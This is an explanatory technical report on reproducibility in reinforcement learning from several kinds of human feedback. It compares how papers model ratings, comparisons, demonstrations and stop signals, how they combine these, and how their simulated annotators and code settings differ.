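# Reproducibility and shared tools in research on learning from several kinds of human feedback

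## What goes into an experiment on learning from several kinds of feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a computer program to act when nobody can write a precise formula for success. People judge or guide the program's behaviour, a model learns from their responses to predict how good any behaviour is, and the program then trains to score well on those predictions. RLHF is best known for helping to train large language models, though much of the basic research uses video games and simulated robots. The usual feedback is a comparison, in which a person sees two examples of behaviour and picks the better one. People can also give scores, show how to do a task, correct a mistake, describe what matters or stop the program. Researchers have begun to study which of these feedback types work best and whether several together work better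 than one.

The way researchers build experiments on learning from human feedback makes their results hard to compare. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) wrote in *B-Pref* that the lack of a common benchmark made it difficult to compare design decisions across papers, even when every paper used comparisons as feedback. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) wrote in *RLHF-Blender* that a shortage of standard tools was holding back the systematic study of diverse feedback.

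### The training loop

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is the world it acts in, usually a simulation. At each time step, the agent observes a state and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state. For a simulated walking robot, the state might list joint angles and speeds, and the action might set the force of each motor. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, which in modern work is usually a neural network.

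In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment also produces a reward, a number that rates each action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode or part of one. Researchers often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is at most 1. Three rewards of 1 in a row give a return of 3 without discounting and 2.71 with γ = 0.9.

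Somebody has to write the reward function, and for a task such as scrambling an egg it is not clear how. A person could in principle score every action by hand, but deep reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this with a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict reward from a small number of human judgements. Their system ran three processes at once:

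1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm updates it to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of segments, short stretches of states and actions, and shows them to a person as clips of one to two seconds. The person says which is better.
3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, and its new predictions go back to the policy.

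The human answers covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment.

Experiments can run the loop continuously (online), or train a reward model on a fixed set of labelled behaviour and then train the agent (offline). *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) covers both settings.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, worked offline, with datasets of 10,000 segments sampled from agents at different stages of training. Offline experiments are easier to repeat, but they can't collect new feedback as the agent's behaviour changes. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback online kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models are well defined only for behaviour like that in the data.

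### Six feedback types and the stop signal

The six feedback types that Metz and colleagues studied come in pairs, and a driving instructor might use all of them.

A *rating* is a score for a single segment, from 1 to 10 in their experiments. For example, the instructor gives a parking attempt a 7. A *comparison* is a judgment that one of two segments is better or that they are equal, as when the instructor judges the second attempt better than the first.

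A *demonstration* is an example of good behaviour that is not tied to anything specific the agent did, as when a driving instructor takes the wheel and parks the car. A *correction* is an improved version of one of the agent's own segments. For example, if the learner takes a corner too wide, the instructor drives the same corner again, tighter.

A *description* assigns a value to features of a situation wherever they occur, for example that driving fast past a school is bad. A *descriptive preference* ranks two such sets of features, for example that braking before a bend is better than braking in it.

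Another kind of feedback is the *stop signal*, which a person uses to end behaviour that has become unacceptable, as when a driving instructor hits the second brake pedal. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for learning one reward function from several feedback types, gives safety stops in robotics as a familiar case and notes that few researchers have tried to learn from them.

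The types of feedback differ in what they require of a person and in what information they provide. As Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a rating has no built-in point of reference, so the annotator has to stay consistent. A comparison has a built-in reference, but each answer provides little information. A demonstration provides a lot, but only someone who can do the task can give one, and the reward remains uncertain outside the situations it covers. A stop shows what to avoid but gives little information about what to do instead. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore class stops as a supplement to other feedback, although Baur and colleagues also trained reward models on stops alone.

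The amount of feedback also matters, because it alone can change how the types of feedback rank. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how far each type narrows down the possible reward functions in a small test environment. Demonstrations narrowed them most when there were five pieces of feedback, but comparisons did when feedback was unlimited.

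### From a choice to a reward

Most reward models that learn from comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. For two segments A and B with returns R(A) and R(B), it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·R(A)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))]

The rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably the annotator picks the better segment. If the two segments have returns of 3 and 1 and β is 1, the probability of picking the better one is exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(1)) = 20.09 / (20.09 + 2.72), or about 0.88. This probability falls to about 0.73 when β is 0.5 and to 0.5 when β is 0. As β grows without limit, it approaches 1.

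In training, the returns are unknown, so the algorithm adjusts the reward model until the probabilities it implies fit the choices people made. Comparisons cannot determine the rewards completely. Returns of 103 and 101 also give 0.88, because only the difference counts, and doubling β while halving every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training the agent. They also changed the formula to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better clip is, which lowers the 0.88 to 0.84.

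The same reasoning extends well beyond comparisons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which a person is more likely to choose options with higher reward. Their theory, reward-rational choice, needs two ingredients. The choice set contains the options the person had, whether or not anyone displayed them. The grounding function, ψ, translates each option into behaviour, since a spoken sentence or the press of a button has no reward of its own. The probability of choosing option c is then:

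P(c) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / (the sum of the same expression over every option in the choice set)

With two segments in the choice set, this is the Bradley–Terry model. For a demonstration, the choice set holds every behaviour the person could have shown. For an off switch, it holds two options, pressing and not pressing, so a press is treated as a comparison between two paths. Pressing corresponds to the robot's path up to that moment followed by standing still, and not pressing to the path the robot would have completed. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, a researcher can multiply their probabilities and learn from all of them together.

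Two teams can accept all this and still write different code. If nobody displayed the choice set, a team has to guess it, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess may produce a worse reward. The sum over all possible behaviour is often too large to compute, so each team needs an approximation. A team must also decide whether to score whole paths by their reward or single actions by their Q-value, the return to expect after taking that action. Jeon and colleagues also say that the theory will not fit every type of feedback.

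Papers can model the same kind of feedback very differently, as they do with stop signals. Larian and colleagues follow the off-switch approach and compare the halted path with the continued one. Baur and colleagues model when the stop happens. In their model, the chance that a person intervenes rises at each step with the agent's accumulated mistakes, and older mistakes can count for less. Papers also differ on demonstrations. Both of those teams compare the Q-value of each demonstrated action with those of the alternatives, whereas Metz and colleagues pair each demonstration with a segment of random behaviour and treat the pair as a comparison. They chose random behaviour on empirical rather than theoretical grounds, because it worked better in their experiments than other imperfect behaviour.

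Ratings fit the choice formula least well. In Metz and colleagues' formal account, a person rating a segment chooses among all possible scores, and every score maps to that same segment. The formula therefore makes all scores equally likely whatever the reward, so a rating would carry no information. Metz and colleagues get a usable signal by adding a separate requirement that the segment's reward equal its score.

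### Why programs stand in for people

Many RLHF studies use a simulated annotator instead of human annotators. This is a program that produces feedback from the ground-truth reward, which is built into the environment and hidden from the learner. For demonstrations and corrections, the program can use an expert policy already trained on that reward.

Time is one reason. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who took three to five seconds per comparison, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Metz and colleagues generated five datasets of 10,000 segments for each of ten environments. At the contractors' pace, judging each segment once would take roughly 400 to 700 hours for a single feedback type.

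Simulated annotators also make it possible to score an agent. Researchers cannot observe a person's true reward function, so they cannot calculate how well an agent has satisfied it. With a simulated annotator, as Lee and colleagues explain, researchers can score the agent using the same reward that generated the feedback. The measure is policy performance, the ground-truth return of the agent trained on the learned reward. Simulated feedback cannot establish how well the method would work with people, who may be biased, inconsistent or swayed by context. Baur and colleagues list their reliance on synthetic feedback as a limitation for that reason.

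### Getting the same result again

Reproduction means obtaining a paper's result again with its own code and data, while replication means obtaining it with a new implementation or new data. Older computing papers may use the words the other way round, because the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that certifies results, swapped its definitions in 2020 to match other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*). *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) uses "replicable" only for work that holds up on new data, and calls a result "robust" if it holds up under a new analysis of the same data, such as a rewritten program.

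The two checks catch different faults. Rerunning the public code of Metz and colleagues can confirm their numbers, but it also repeats any bug in the code. Writing new generators for the six feedback types from the published description tests whether the finding depends on that one program. This requires a full description, which papers often lack. Pineau and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Raff of 255 papers, in which 63.5% of results could be replicated. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply, though authors with sound results may have been more willing to help. According to *Position* (2026), reproduction faces a more basic obstacle because researchers often do not release their code or data.

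### The choices behind a score

A reproducible result may still not be comparable with another paper's. Metz and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both used simulated annotators to test comparisons, the most widely studied feedback type. Their experiments used the same kind of loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, but differed at least partly in everything else. In the table, a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices.

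| Choice | Metz and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model loss | Cross-entropy on Bradley–Terry probabilities | Cross-entropy on Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Annotator | Prefers the higher discounted return, skips near-ties; added noise in some runs | Six versions, from error-free to short-sighted |
| Environments and versions | Six MuJoCo robots (all v5), one Meta-World task (sweep-into-v2), three driving tasks (all v0) | Two DeepMind Control Suite robots, two Meta-World tasks |
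| Reinforcement-learning code | Stable-Baselines3 and RL Baselines3 Zoo, both version 2.3.2 | One algorithm from Stable-Baselines3, another from a separate public release |
| Scoring rule | Return averaged over five seeds | Return divided by that of an agent trained on the ground-truth reward, or success rate on Meta-World tasks; average of the middle half of ten runs |

The problem remains even when studies have authors in common. The 2025 study by Metz and colleagues and the 2026 study by Baur and colleagues share three authors, and both cover ratings, comparisons and demonstrations, but they have no environments in common.

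## Why does the same kind of feedback give different reward models in different papers?

For most feedback types, researchers have published more than one formula linking a person's response to reward, and each formula gives a different training objective. Metz et al. and Baur et al. would therefore have trained different reward models even if they had used the same environments and the same feedback.

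Most of these formulas give a likelihood, which is the probability that a person would give the response they gave if a particular reward function were true. Training reduces a loss equal to the negative logarithm of this likelihood, so a response with probability 0.88 adds 0.13 to the loss and one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69.

### Ratings

Metz and colleagues turn their requirement that a segment's return equal its rating into a squared error:

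loss = (v − R̂(ξ))²

Here ξ is the segment, v is its rating from 1 to 10, and R̂(ξ) is the sum of the model's predicted rewards over the segment.

Baur and colleagues use the ordered logit, a statistical model for answers that have an order but no fixed spacing:

P(rating = k) = F(ψₖ − R(ξ)) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R(ξ))

R(ξ) is the segment's return, and F is the logistic function, F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The cutpoints ψ divide the range of possible returns into one bracket per rating, with the lowest cutpoint at minus infinity and the highest at plus infinity. The rater perceives the return with random error and gives the rating whose bracket contains the perceived value.

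Suppose a person rates a segment 2 on a three-point scale, and the reward model currently predicts a return of 1. The squared error is (2 − 1)² = 1, and training raises the predicted return towards 2. Under the ordered logit with cutpoints at 0 and 2, the rating has a probability of F(2 − 1) − F(0 − 1) = 0.73 − 0.27, or about 0.46. This probability is highest when the predicted return is 1, midway between the cutpoints, so the rating does not change the prediction.

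Squared error and the ordered logit differ more at the top of the scale. If the person gives the top rating of 3 and the model predicts a return of 5, squared error pulls the prediction down to 3. The ordered logit pushes it up, because the top rating has a probability of 0.73 at a return of 3 and 0.95 at a return of 5. With the ordered logit, only other terms in the objective keep the predicted return from growing without limit.

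Squared error suits a rater for whom the step from 2 to 3 means as much as the step from 8 to 9. The ordered logit allows uneven steps, as with a rater who saves the top score for near-perfect behaviour, but it still assumes that all raters share the same cutpoints. Each team also simulated a rater who fits its own loss, so neither study can show which loss suits people better. Metz and colleagues divided the range of returns into ten bins of equal width, while Baur and colleagues placed cutpoints at percentiles, so that their five scores came up about equally often.

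Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) describe another objective, taken from earlier work on ratings, in their paper on *Uni-RLHF*, a platform for collecting and learning from several feedback types. This objective rescales the predicted return to between 0 and 1, divides that range into one band per rating, and trains the model as a classifier to pick the right band. Their experiments covered other feedback types, so they did not test it.

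In the squared-error version, segment length and discounting matter as much as the formula. A segment has 50 steps unless the episode ends early, and its rating applies to the whole segment. A rating of 7 therefore implies an average reward of 0.14 per step over 50 steps, but 0.7 per step if the episode ended after ten. Metz and colleagues computed ratings from discounted returns, but their published loss adds up predicted rewards without discounting. In their driving tasks the discount factor is 0.8, so the first ten steps of a 50-step segment carry 89% of the weight in the rating, but the loss weights all 50 steps equally. The mismatch is much smaller in their walking tasks, where the factor is at least 0.98.

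### Comparisons and corrections

Comparisons are the nearest thing to a settled case. Metz and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues and Lee and colleagues all use the same cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y_A · log P(A preferred to B) + y_B · log P(B preferred to A)]

The probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry model. The labels (y_A, y_B) are (1, 0) if the person preferred A and (0, 1) if the person preferred B.

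The three teams handle ties differently. Lee and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues record a tie as 0.5 and 0.5, which trains the model to give both segments the same return. Metz and colleagues skip near-ties, so their reward models get no training examples of two equally good segments. Yuan and colleagues also allow graded answers, such as 0.75 and 0.25 for a slight preference.

Even the rationality coefficient, β, can mean different things. Baur and colleagues set β to 5 for their simulated comparisons but apply it to the average reward per step. For a segment of 32 steps, this is the same as applying a β of about 0.16 to the summed reward.

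Papers also disagree about what people compare. The usual formula assumes that they compare the rewards collected in each segment. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested an alternative based on regret, which is how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. For example, a driver who crawls along a motorway may collect more reward in one minute than a driver stuck in a city, but have higher regret because they could have done much better. In an experiment with segments of 1 to 20 steps, each formula was used to simulate preferences and then to learn from them. The regret formula usually led to better performance. This suggests that preferences based on regret would be more informative, but the test can't show that people form their preferences that way.

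The design of the network can change the formula too. One of Yuan and colleagues' reward models is a transformer, a network that processes a whole sequence and can relate its parts. It predicts the reward at each step from that step and the ones before it, and gives each step an importance weight. The program then compares the weighted sums of the rewards, so two segments with equal unweighted totals can have different chances of winning the comparison.

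For corrections, Metz and colleagues reuse the comparison loss and treat the corrected segment as preferred to the original. Baur and colleagues did not model corrections, though they say a likelihood could be derived in the same way as their other likelihoods.

### Demonstrations

Metz and colleagues' pairing of each demonstration with random behaviour gives this loss when β is 1:

loss = −log( exp(R̂(demo)) / [exp(R̂(demo)) + exp(R̂(random))] )

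Treating a demonstration as preferred to a random segment assumes only that the demonstrator does better than chance, but the model learns little from the comparison. Once the demonstration's predicted return is 5 higher than the random segment's, the predicted probability that the demonstration is preferred is 0.993, and further training changes the model very little. The loss therefore doesn't train the model to separate excellent behaviour from merely competent behaviour.

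Baur and colleagues' comparison of each demonstrated action with its alternatives takes the form of a Boltzmann policy:

P(demonstration) = the product, over its steps, of exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(s, b))

At each step, s is the state, a is the action the person took, and b runs over every action the person could have taken. Q is the action's Q-value, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. If the person chooses between two actions with Q-values of 1.0 and 0.8, they pick the better one with probability 0.73 when β is 5 and 0.88 when β is 10. The team used both values of β, with 10 for simple grid worlds.

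The Boltzmann model extracts more information from each demonstration because every step carries information about the alternatives. It also assumes more about the demonstrator, who must have a good idea of each action's long-run consequences. The model needs Q-values, which a reward model doesn't supply, so Baur and colleagues train a second network to predict them and penalise differences between the reward at each step and Q(s, a) − γ·Q(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The Boltzmann model also requires a sum over actions, which is easy when an agent has only a few, but harder for most of Metz and colleagues' tasks, where a motor can exert any force within a range.

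### Stops and descriptions

Baur and colleagues' likelihood for stops starts from the cost of a single mistake, Δ, the gap between the Q-value of the best action and that of the action taken. The probability that the person stops the agent at step τ, given no earlier stop, is the hazard:

h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ · Σₜ ρ^(τ−t) · Δₜ)

The sum runs over all steps up to τ. The coefficient λ sets how impatient the person is, and ρ sets how long a mistake stays in memory. The probability of a stop at exactly step τ is h(τ) times the probability of no stop at any earlier step.

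Suppose an agent makes a mistake with a cost of 0.5 at each of its first two steps, λ is 1, and ρ is 0.1, the value Baur and colleagues used. The hazard is 0.39 at the first step and 0.42 at the second, so the probability of a stop at exactly the second step is 0.61 × 0.42, or about 0.26. The small ρ describes a supervisor with a very short memory, for whom a mistake made two steps ago counts for only 1% of its original cost. In this model too, a segment without a stop is evidence that the agent made few serious mistakes.

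Similar ideas of descriptive feedback can be implemented very differently. Metz and colleagues group similar state-action pairs into 10,000 clusters, average the ground-truth reward in each, and fit the reward model to those averages by squared error. For descriptive preferences, they compare two clusters and use the usual cross-entropy loss. A cluster's average reward is close to a direct reading of the ground-truth reward at a single step, so it is far more informative than anything a person is likely to say. The strong results for descriptions in their experiments may therefore not carry over to descriptions given by people.

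Yuan and colleagues collect feedback on features, which they call attribute feedback. An annotator compares two segments on each of several attributes, such as a walking robot's speed and stride, and one model learns to score segments on every attribute. The researchers then choose target scores, label the segment closer to the target as better, and train a reward model on those labels. They use two other feedback types on the platform, key moments and highlighted parts of an image, to train a predictor whose output becomes an extra input to the policy, and they describe no reward model for either type.

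### Two ways to combine feedback types

A researcher who has several feedback types must also decide how they join. Post-hoc averaging trains one reward model per type and averages their predictions. The predictions come on different scales. Ratings from 1 to 10 give rewards of up to 0.2 per step over 50 steps, descriptions give rewards in the environment's own units, and comparisons fix no scale of their own. In early trials, Metz and colleagues therefore normalised each model's predictions before averaging:

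r(s, a) = (1/M) · Σₘ (rₘ(s, a) − μₘ) / σₘ

M is the number of feedback types, rₘ is the reward predicted by the model for type m, and μₘ and σₘ are the running mean and standard deviation of its predictions.

How the rewards are scaled can change which action the agent chooses. Suppose the comparison model gives actions A and B rewards of 2 and 1, while the rating model gives them 0.1 and 0.3. A plain average favours A, by 1.05 to 0.65. If the two models' predictions have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the normalised average favours B. Metz and colleagues describe the normalisation in an appendix on those early trials, but they mention only an average when describing the main experiments. Anyone repeating the work therefore has to check the code.

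Normalising assumes that every type of feedback should have equal weight. A reward model that has learned nothing still produces noise, and dividing by its standard deviation gives that noise as much influence as a good model's predictions. The running statistics also change as the agent's behaviour changes, so the combined reward shifts during training even though the reward models stay fixed.

Metz and colleagues tried a second version that weights each model based on the inverse of its uncertainty. They measured uncertainty by the spread of predictions within each model's ensemble, a set of slightly different versions of the same model. This weighting is fair only if the models share a scale, because multiplying all of a model's predictions by ten also multiplies their spread by ten. They acknowledge that the uncertainty estimates may be poorly calibrated.

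Scale matters in the same way when a learned reward is combined with other kinds of reward. *FLOORA* (2026) presents a small language model for architectural design, trained on an unbounded reward-model score together with geometric and functional checks that score between 0 and 1. Without normalisation, the learned score can dominate. In tests with three seeds, a normalisation scale of 3 gave the best balance, and raising it to 10 made the designs worse on both checks.

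Baur and colleagues avoid separate reward models altogether with MAVRL, their method for learning one reward function from all the feedback. Its network predicts a mean and a variance for each reward instead of a single number, and training maximises:

Σₘ average[log Pₘ(feedback)] − λ_KL · KL + λ_TD · L_TD

The first part adds up the average log-likelihood of each type of feedback. KL measures how far the predicted rewards differ from a prior that assumes rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. L_TD measures how well the predicted rewards agree with the Q-values.

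Earlier methods that added several losses together had to choose weights for the different feedback types. Baur and colleagues argue that any such weights would be arbitrary for one demonstration and 25 comparisons, and their joint method has no hand-set weights. Its likelihoods all refer to the same rewards, so their scales cannot diverge. In their tests, the joint method beat post-hoc averaging.

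However, some of the weighting has moved into the annotator parameters. When the model predicts equal returns for two segments, a comparison pushes those predictions apart with a strength proportional to β, so doubling β has the same effect as doubling a weight. The cutpoints, λ and ρ affect the balance in a similar way. Baur and colleagues reply that these parameters describe the annotator, which gives them a meaning that an arbitrary weight lacks, and that the model could infer them from data. In most of their experiments, they knew the right values because they had simulated the annotators, but these values are unknown for real people.

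Averaging within each type of feedback also affects the reward model. Bayes' rule, which motivates the method, would add up the log-likelihoods of all the individual responses, so 256 comparisons would contribute 256 terms. The published objective instead averages within each type, which gives comparisons as a whole the same weight as demonstrations, however many there are of each. For one set of experiments, the team also tuned a setting that switches "importance weighting" on or off, but a reader would need the code to find out what it weights. The coefficients λ_KL and λ_TD need tuning too. Baur and colleagues searched values between 0.001 and 2 and report stable performance over a broad range, although demonstrations and stops require a λ_TD above zero.

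### Settings left to the code

Two teams that use the same formulas can still build and train their networks differently. The table compares three sets of these choices. Lee and colleagues made the same choices for both methods they tested, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, which train the agent differently but share a reward model design. PrefPPO is their rewrite of Christiano and colleagues' method. PPO and SAC are common reinforcement-learning algorithms.

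| Setting | Metz and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Baur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Six layers, 256 units each | Three layers, 256 units each | Two layers, with a tuned width of 16 to 256 units |
| Ensemble | Four overlapping versions of one network (Masksembles) | Three separate networks | None; one network predicts a mean and a variance |
| Segment length | Up to 50 steps; one step for descriptions | 50 steps in the Control Suite, 25 in Meta-World | 10 steps in grid worlds, 32 elsewhere |
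| Discounting within a segment | In the simulated feedback but not in the loss | Only in the short-sighted annotator | In the definition of return; simulated comparisons and ratings then divide by segment length |
| Output scaling | Running standardisation for PPO agents, none for SAC agents | Predictions limited to between −1 and 1 | Prior with mean 0 and variance 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 in grid worlds, 0.0001 elsewhere |
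| When training stops | After 100 passes through the data, or five without improvement | No rule given | At convergence |

Masksembles replaces an ensemble of separate networks with a single network. Fixed masks switch off different parts of it, so it gives four predictions with little more computation than one would need. Metz and colleagues chose it to save computing time and memory, citing earlier evidence that it often performs about as well as separate networks.

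These settings also interact. Lee and colleagues use the tanh function to keep each predicted reward between −1 and 1. If β is 1 and each segment is a single step, the returns of two segments can differ by at most 2, so the model can't give any preference a probability above 88%. With 50 steps, the returns can differ by up to 100, and the limit on rewards hardly matters. A researcher who shortened the segments would also cap the model's confidence, perhaps without noticing.

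Papers also differ in network size, output function and what happens when an episode ends in the middle of a segment. The reward models in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) have five hidden layers that narrow from 512 units to 32, in an ensemble of seven. *PREDILECT* (2024), which adds language-based explanations to comparisons, reports a reward model written from scratch from Christiano and colleagues' description. That model has three layers of 256 units and a tanh output, whereas Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a constant spread. Yuan and colleagues use tanh for most tasks but dropped it for images, where they found it unstable. When an episode ends mid-segment, PREDILECT's program restarts the environment and continues the same segment, while Metz and colleagues' program cuts the segment short.

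### Tests that change one setting at a time

Some of these choices have a measurable effect, but the effect varies, most clearly with ensembles. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports no benefit from averaging the predictions of 5 or 20 reward models that were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in their random starting values. In early trials by Metz and colleagues, which used single-step feedback, one environment and four training runs, ensembles greatly improved agents trained on comparisons and descriptions but made those trained on ratings, demonstrations and corrections worse.

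Four runs in one environment are weak evidence. But if the pattern holds, using an ensemble for every feedback type, as Metz and colleagues did in their main experiments, would help comparisons and hurt ratings. A reader could then mistake the ensemble's effect for a property of the feedback.

Segment length also matters. *LEMUR* (2026), a study of learning several objectives from comparisons, tested segments of 50, 35 and 1 steps with 300 comparisons per simulated teacher, and longer segments did better. But with the same number of comparisons, longer segments showed the teacher more behaviour, since 300 pairs of 50-step segments contain 30,000 steps and 300 pairs of single steps contain 600. A person would also need more time to watch longer segments. The test therefore supports using them when the number of answers is the main limit, but is weaker evidence when viewing time is.

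Yuan and colleagues tested network design on a larger scale. They trained an ordinary network and a transformer on the same labels from crowd workers, then used the resulting rewards to train policies with three offline reinforcement-learning algorithms, with three seeds each. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, the transformer had the higher average in eight of nine combinations of algorithm and task group. Results on individual tasks were less consistent. On one dataset of a hopping robot, the ordinary network scored 87 and the transformer 23 with one algorithm, but with another the ordinary network scored 2 and the transformer 53. The networks also differed in more than design, because the ordinary network was an ensemble of three with a higher learning rate and the transformer was a single model.

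Other changes make little difference. Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, which replaces labels of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05 so that wrong labels have less effect. The gains were marginal with an annotator who was wrong 10% of the time.

Researchers can avoid this problem by tuning the settings separately for each feedback type, so that none is disadvantaged by settings that suit another. Baur and colleagues did this for every combination of feedback types in every environment. In the experiments with equal amounts of feedback, each search took 125 to 200 trials, and each trial trained the reward model with 10 or 20 seeds. The final experiments used about 270,000 processor-hours, even though the networks were small enough to need no graphics cards. Few groups would have the computing power to do the same for larger environments.

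### One shared version of each loss?

The obvious remedy is a reference implementation, a single tested program for each loss that everyone uses. The case for one is strongest for comparisons, because teams mostly agree on the loss but keep rewriting it. Each rewrite brings new choices about ties, output limits and episode endings that are unrelated to the paper's question. Shared code would make those choices visible and let a researcher change one while keeping the rest fixed. It would also be easy to check. For example, any correct program for the ordered logit must give a probability of 0.46 to the category between cutpoints at 0 and 2 when the return is 1.

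The objection is that researchers are often still trying to find out which loss is right. Ratings have at least three published objectives, and demonstrations have two that place very different demands on the demonstrator. Even for comparisons, the regret formula competes with the standard one. If a popular library offered only squared error for ratings, many researchers would assume evenly spaced scores without defending the assumption, and ratings might look worse than they are. Shared code can also exclude new designs. A library built around a network that predicts one reward per step would not support Yuan and colleagues' importance weights or Baur and colleagues' variances.

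The objection applies to a single official loss for each feedback type, but much less to shared code for each published loss. A library could offer squared error, the ordered logit and the rating classifier, all with the same network and data. MAVRL's design suggests this is practical, since adding a feedback type requires only a new likelihood and leaves the reward network unchanged. Researchers could then train a reward model with each of the three losses on the same scores from real people and see which best predicts held-out scores.

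## How do simulated annotators differ, and how much does it matter?

The results of experiments with simulated feedback depend partly on how the simulated annotator behaves. The simplest annotator for comparisons always prefers the segment with the higher ground-truth return. Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic because people can be imprecise, short-sighted or careless. They wrote SimTeacher, a simulated annotator with settings for five such departures from perfect answers.

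### How SimTeacher answers a question

SimTeacher receives two segments and works through four steps:

1. *Skip.* If both returns fall below a threshold, it discards the pair, as a person might when neither clip shows the desired behaviour.
2. *Tie.* If the returns differ by less than a second threshold, it labels the pair 0.5 and 0.5.
3. *Choose.* Otherwise, it picks a segment at random, using the Bradley–Terry probabilities. A discount factor γ below 1 makes it short-sighted, because it then gives the most weight to rewards near the end of the clip.
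4. *Slip.* With probability ε, it reverses its answer.

Lee and colleagues used an error-free simulated annotator, with infinite β and the other settings switched off, and five versions that each changed one setting: β = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, a skip threshold or a tie threshold. Changing one setting at a time isolates its effect, but a real person may well skip some comparisons, call others ties and make mistakes in the same session.

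These settings are hard to transfer between environments because the same β makes an annotator much more reliable when rewards are large. With β at 1, the annotator picks the better segment 73% of the time when the returns differ by 1, but 99% of the time when they differ by 5.

Lee and colleagues avoided this problem for skips and ties by tying both thresholds to the agent's current performance:

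threshold = 0.1 × (segment length / episode length) × the agent's average return

If an agent earns 400 in a 1,000-step episode, a 50-step segment earns 20 on average, and the threshold is 2. When the agent improves to 800, the threshold rises to 4, so the annotator skips more weak segments and labels more pairs as equal. Two methods tested with the same annotator can therefore face different thresholds because one learns faster.

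Simulated annotators can also discount in opposite directions. With γ at 0.9 and 50-step segments, SimTeacher gives 65% of the weight to the last ten steps. Metz and colleagues discount in the usual direction, which favours the start of the segment.

### When ties help and wrong labels hurt

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO with all six annotators on four robot tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four legs, pressing a button with an arm, and sweeping an object into a hole with an arm. They ran each combination ten times, tuned the settings for each environment, and gave both methods the same exploration phase and way of choosing questions.

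PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most environments, with the largest gains on the arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly well from annotators whose labels were correct, including those who skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did poorly when the annotator chose noisily or reversed 10% of its answers.

On the four-legged robot, ties and skips worked better than perfect labels. Ties probably help because a forced choice hides the size of the difference between two segments. The error-free annotator labels returns of 20.1 and 20.0 the same way as returns of 20 and 2, so training pushes the predictions apart, whereas a tie label pulls them together. Lee and colleagues also found that, on this robot, asking about the pairs the reward model was least certain about produced more ties but better agents.

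Even annotators with the same name can differ between papers. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) followed Lee and colleagues' protocol to test a method that trains several agents to behave differently, so that their segments are easier to tell apart. They describe their annotator as the tie-giving one from B-Pref, but when two segments are nearly tied, it picks a winner at random instead of labelling them 0.5 and 0.5.

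On average, the two rules give the same loss, because the cross-entropy loss is linear in the label. With enough near-ties, the coin flips would largely cancel out. But Driss and colleagues used only 100 comparisons on the two-legged walking task, and with so few, the model can learn individual coin flips as if they were real preferences. When the annotator answered at random for returns within 10% of each other, their method reached a return of about 750 over ten seeds, compared with about 350 for PEBBLE and about 400 for QPA, which draws its comparisons from the agent's recent behaviour. With error-free labels, QPA had performed about as well as the new method. A reader who assumes both papers used the same annotator could wrongly conclude that ties had become harmful.

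### Six types of feedback from one pool of behaviour

SimTeacher produces only comparisons. To simulate six feedback types, Metz and colleagues trained five expert policies per environment and kept the best four. They sampled segments from 20 checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved during training, so the segments ranged from clumsy to expert behaviour. Their program also saved the simulator's state so that it could return to the start of a segment.

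The program computes ratings and comparisons directly from the ground-truth reward. It assigns ratings by sorting discounted returns into ten equal bins, and it drops a comparison pair as a near-tie if the two returns differ by less than 10% of the standard deviation of all returns.

Demonstrations and corrections come from the experts. The program restores a saved state, lets each of the four experts act for the length of a segment, and keeps the attempt with the highest return if it beats the original. This attempt serves as both a demonstration and a correction of the original, so the two feedback types contain the same expert behaviour and differ only in the segment it is compared with. If one type trains better agents than the other in these experiments, expert skill can't be the reason.

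For descriptions, the program forms the 10,000 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. With 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, a cluster holds about 50 state-action pairs on average. Metz and colleagues matched the number of clusters to the number of segments so that each type of feedback would cover the behaviour in similar detail.

### One noise level for every type

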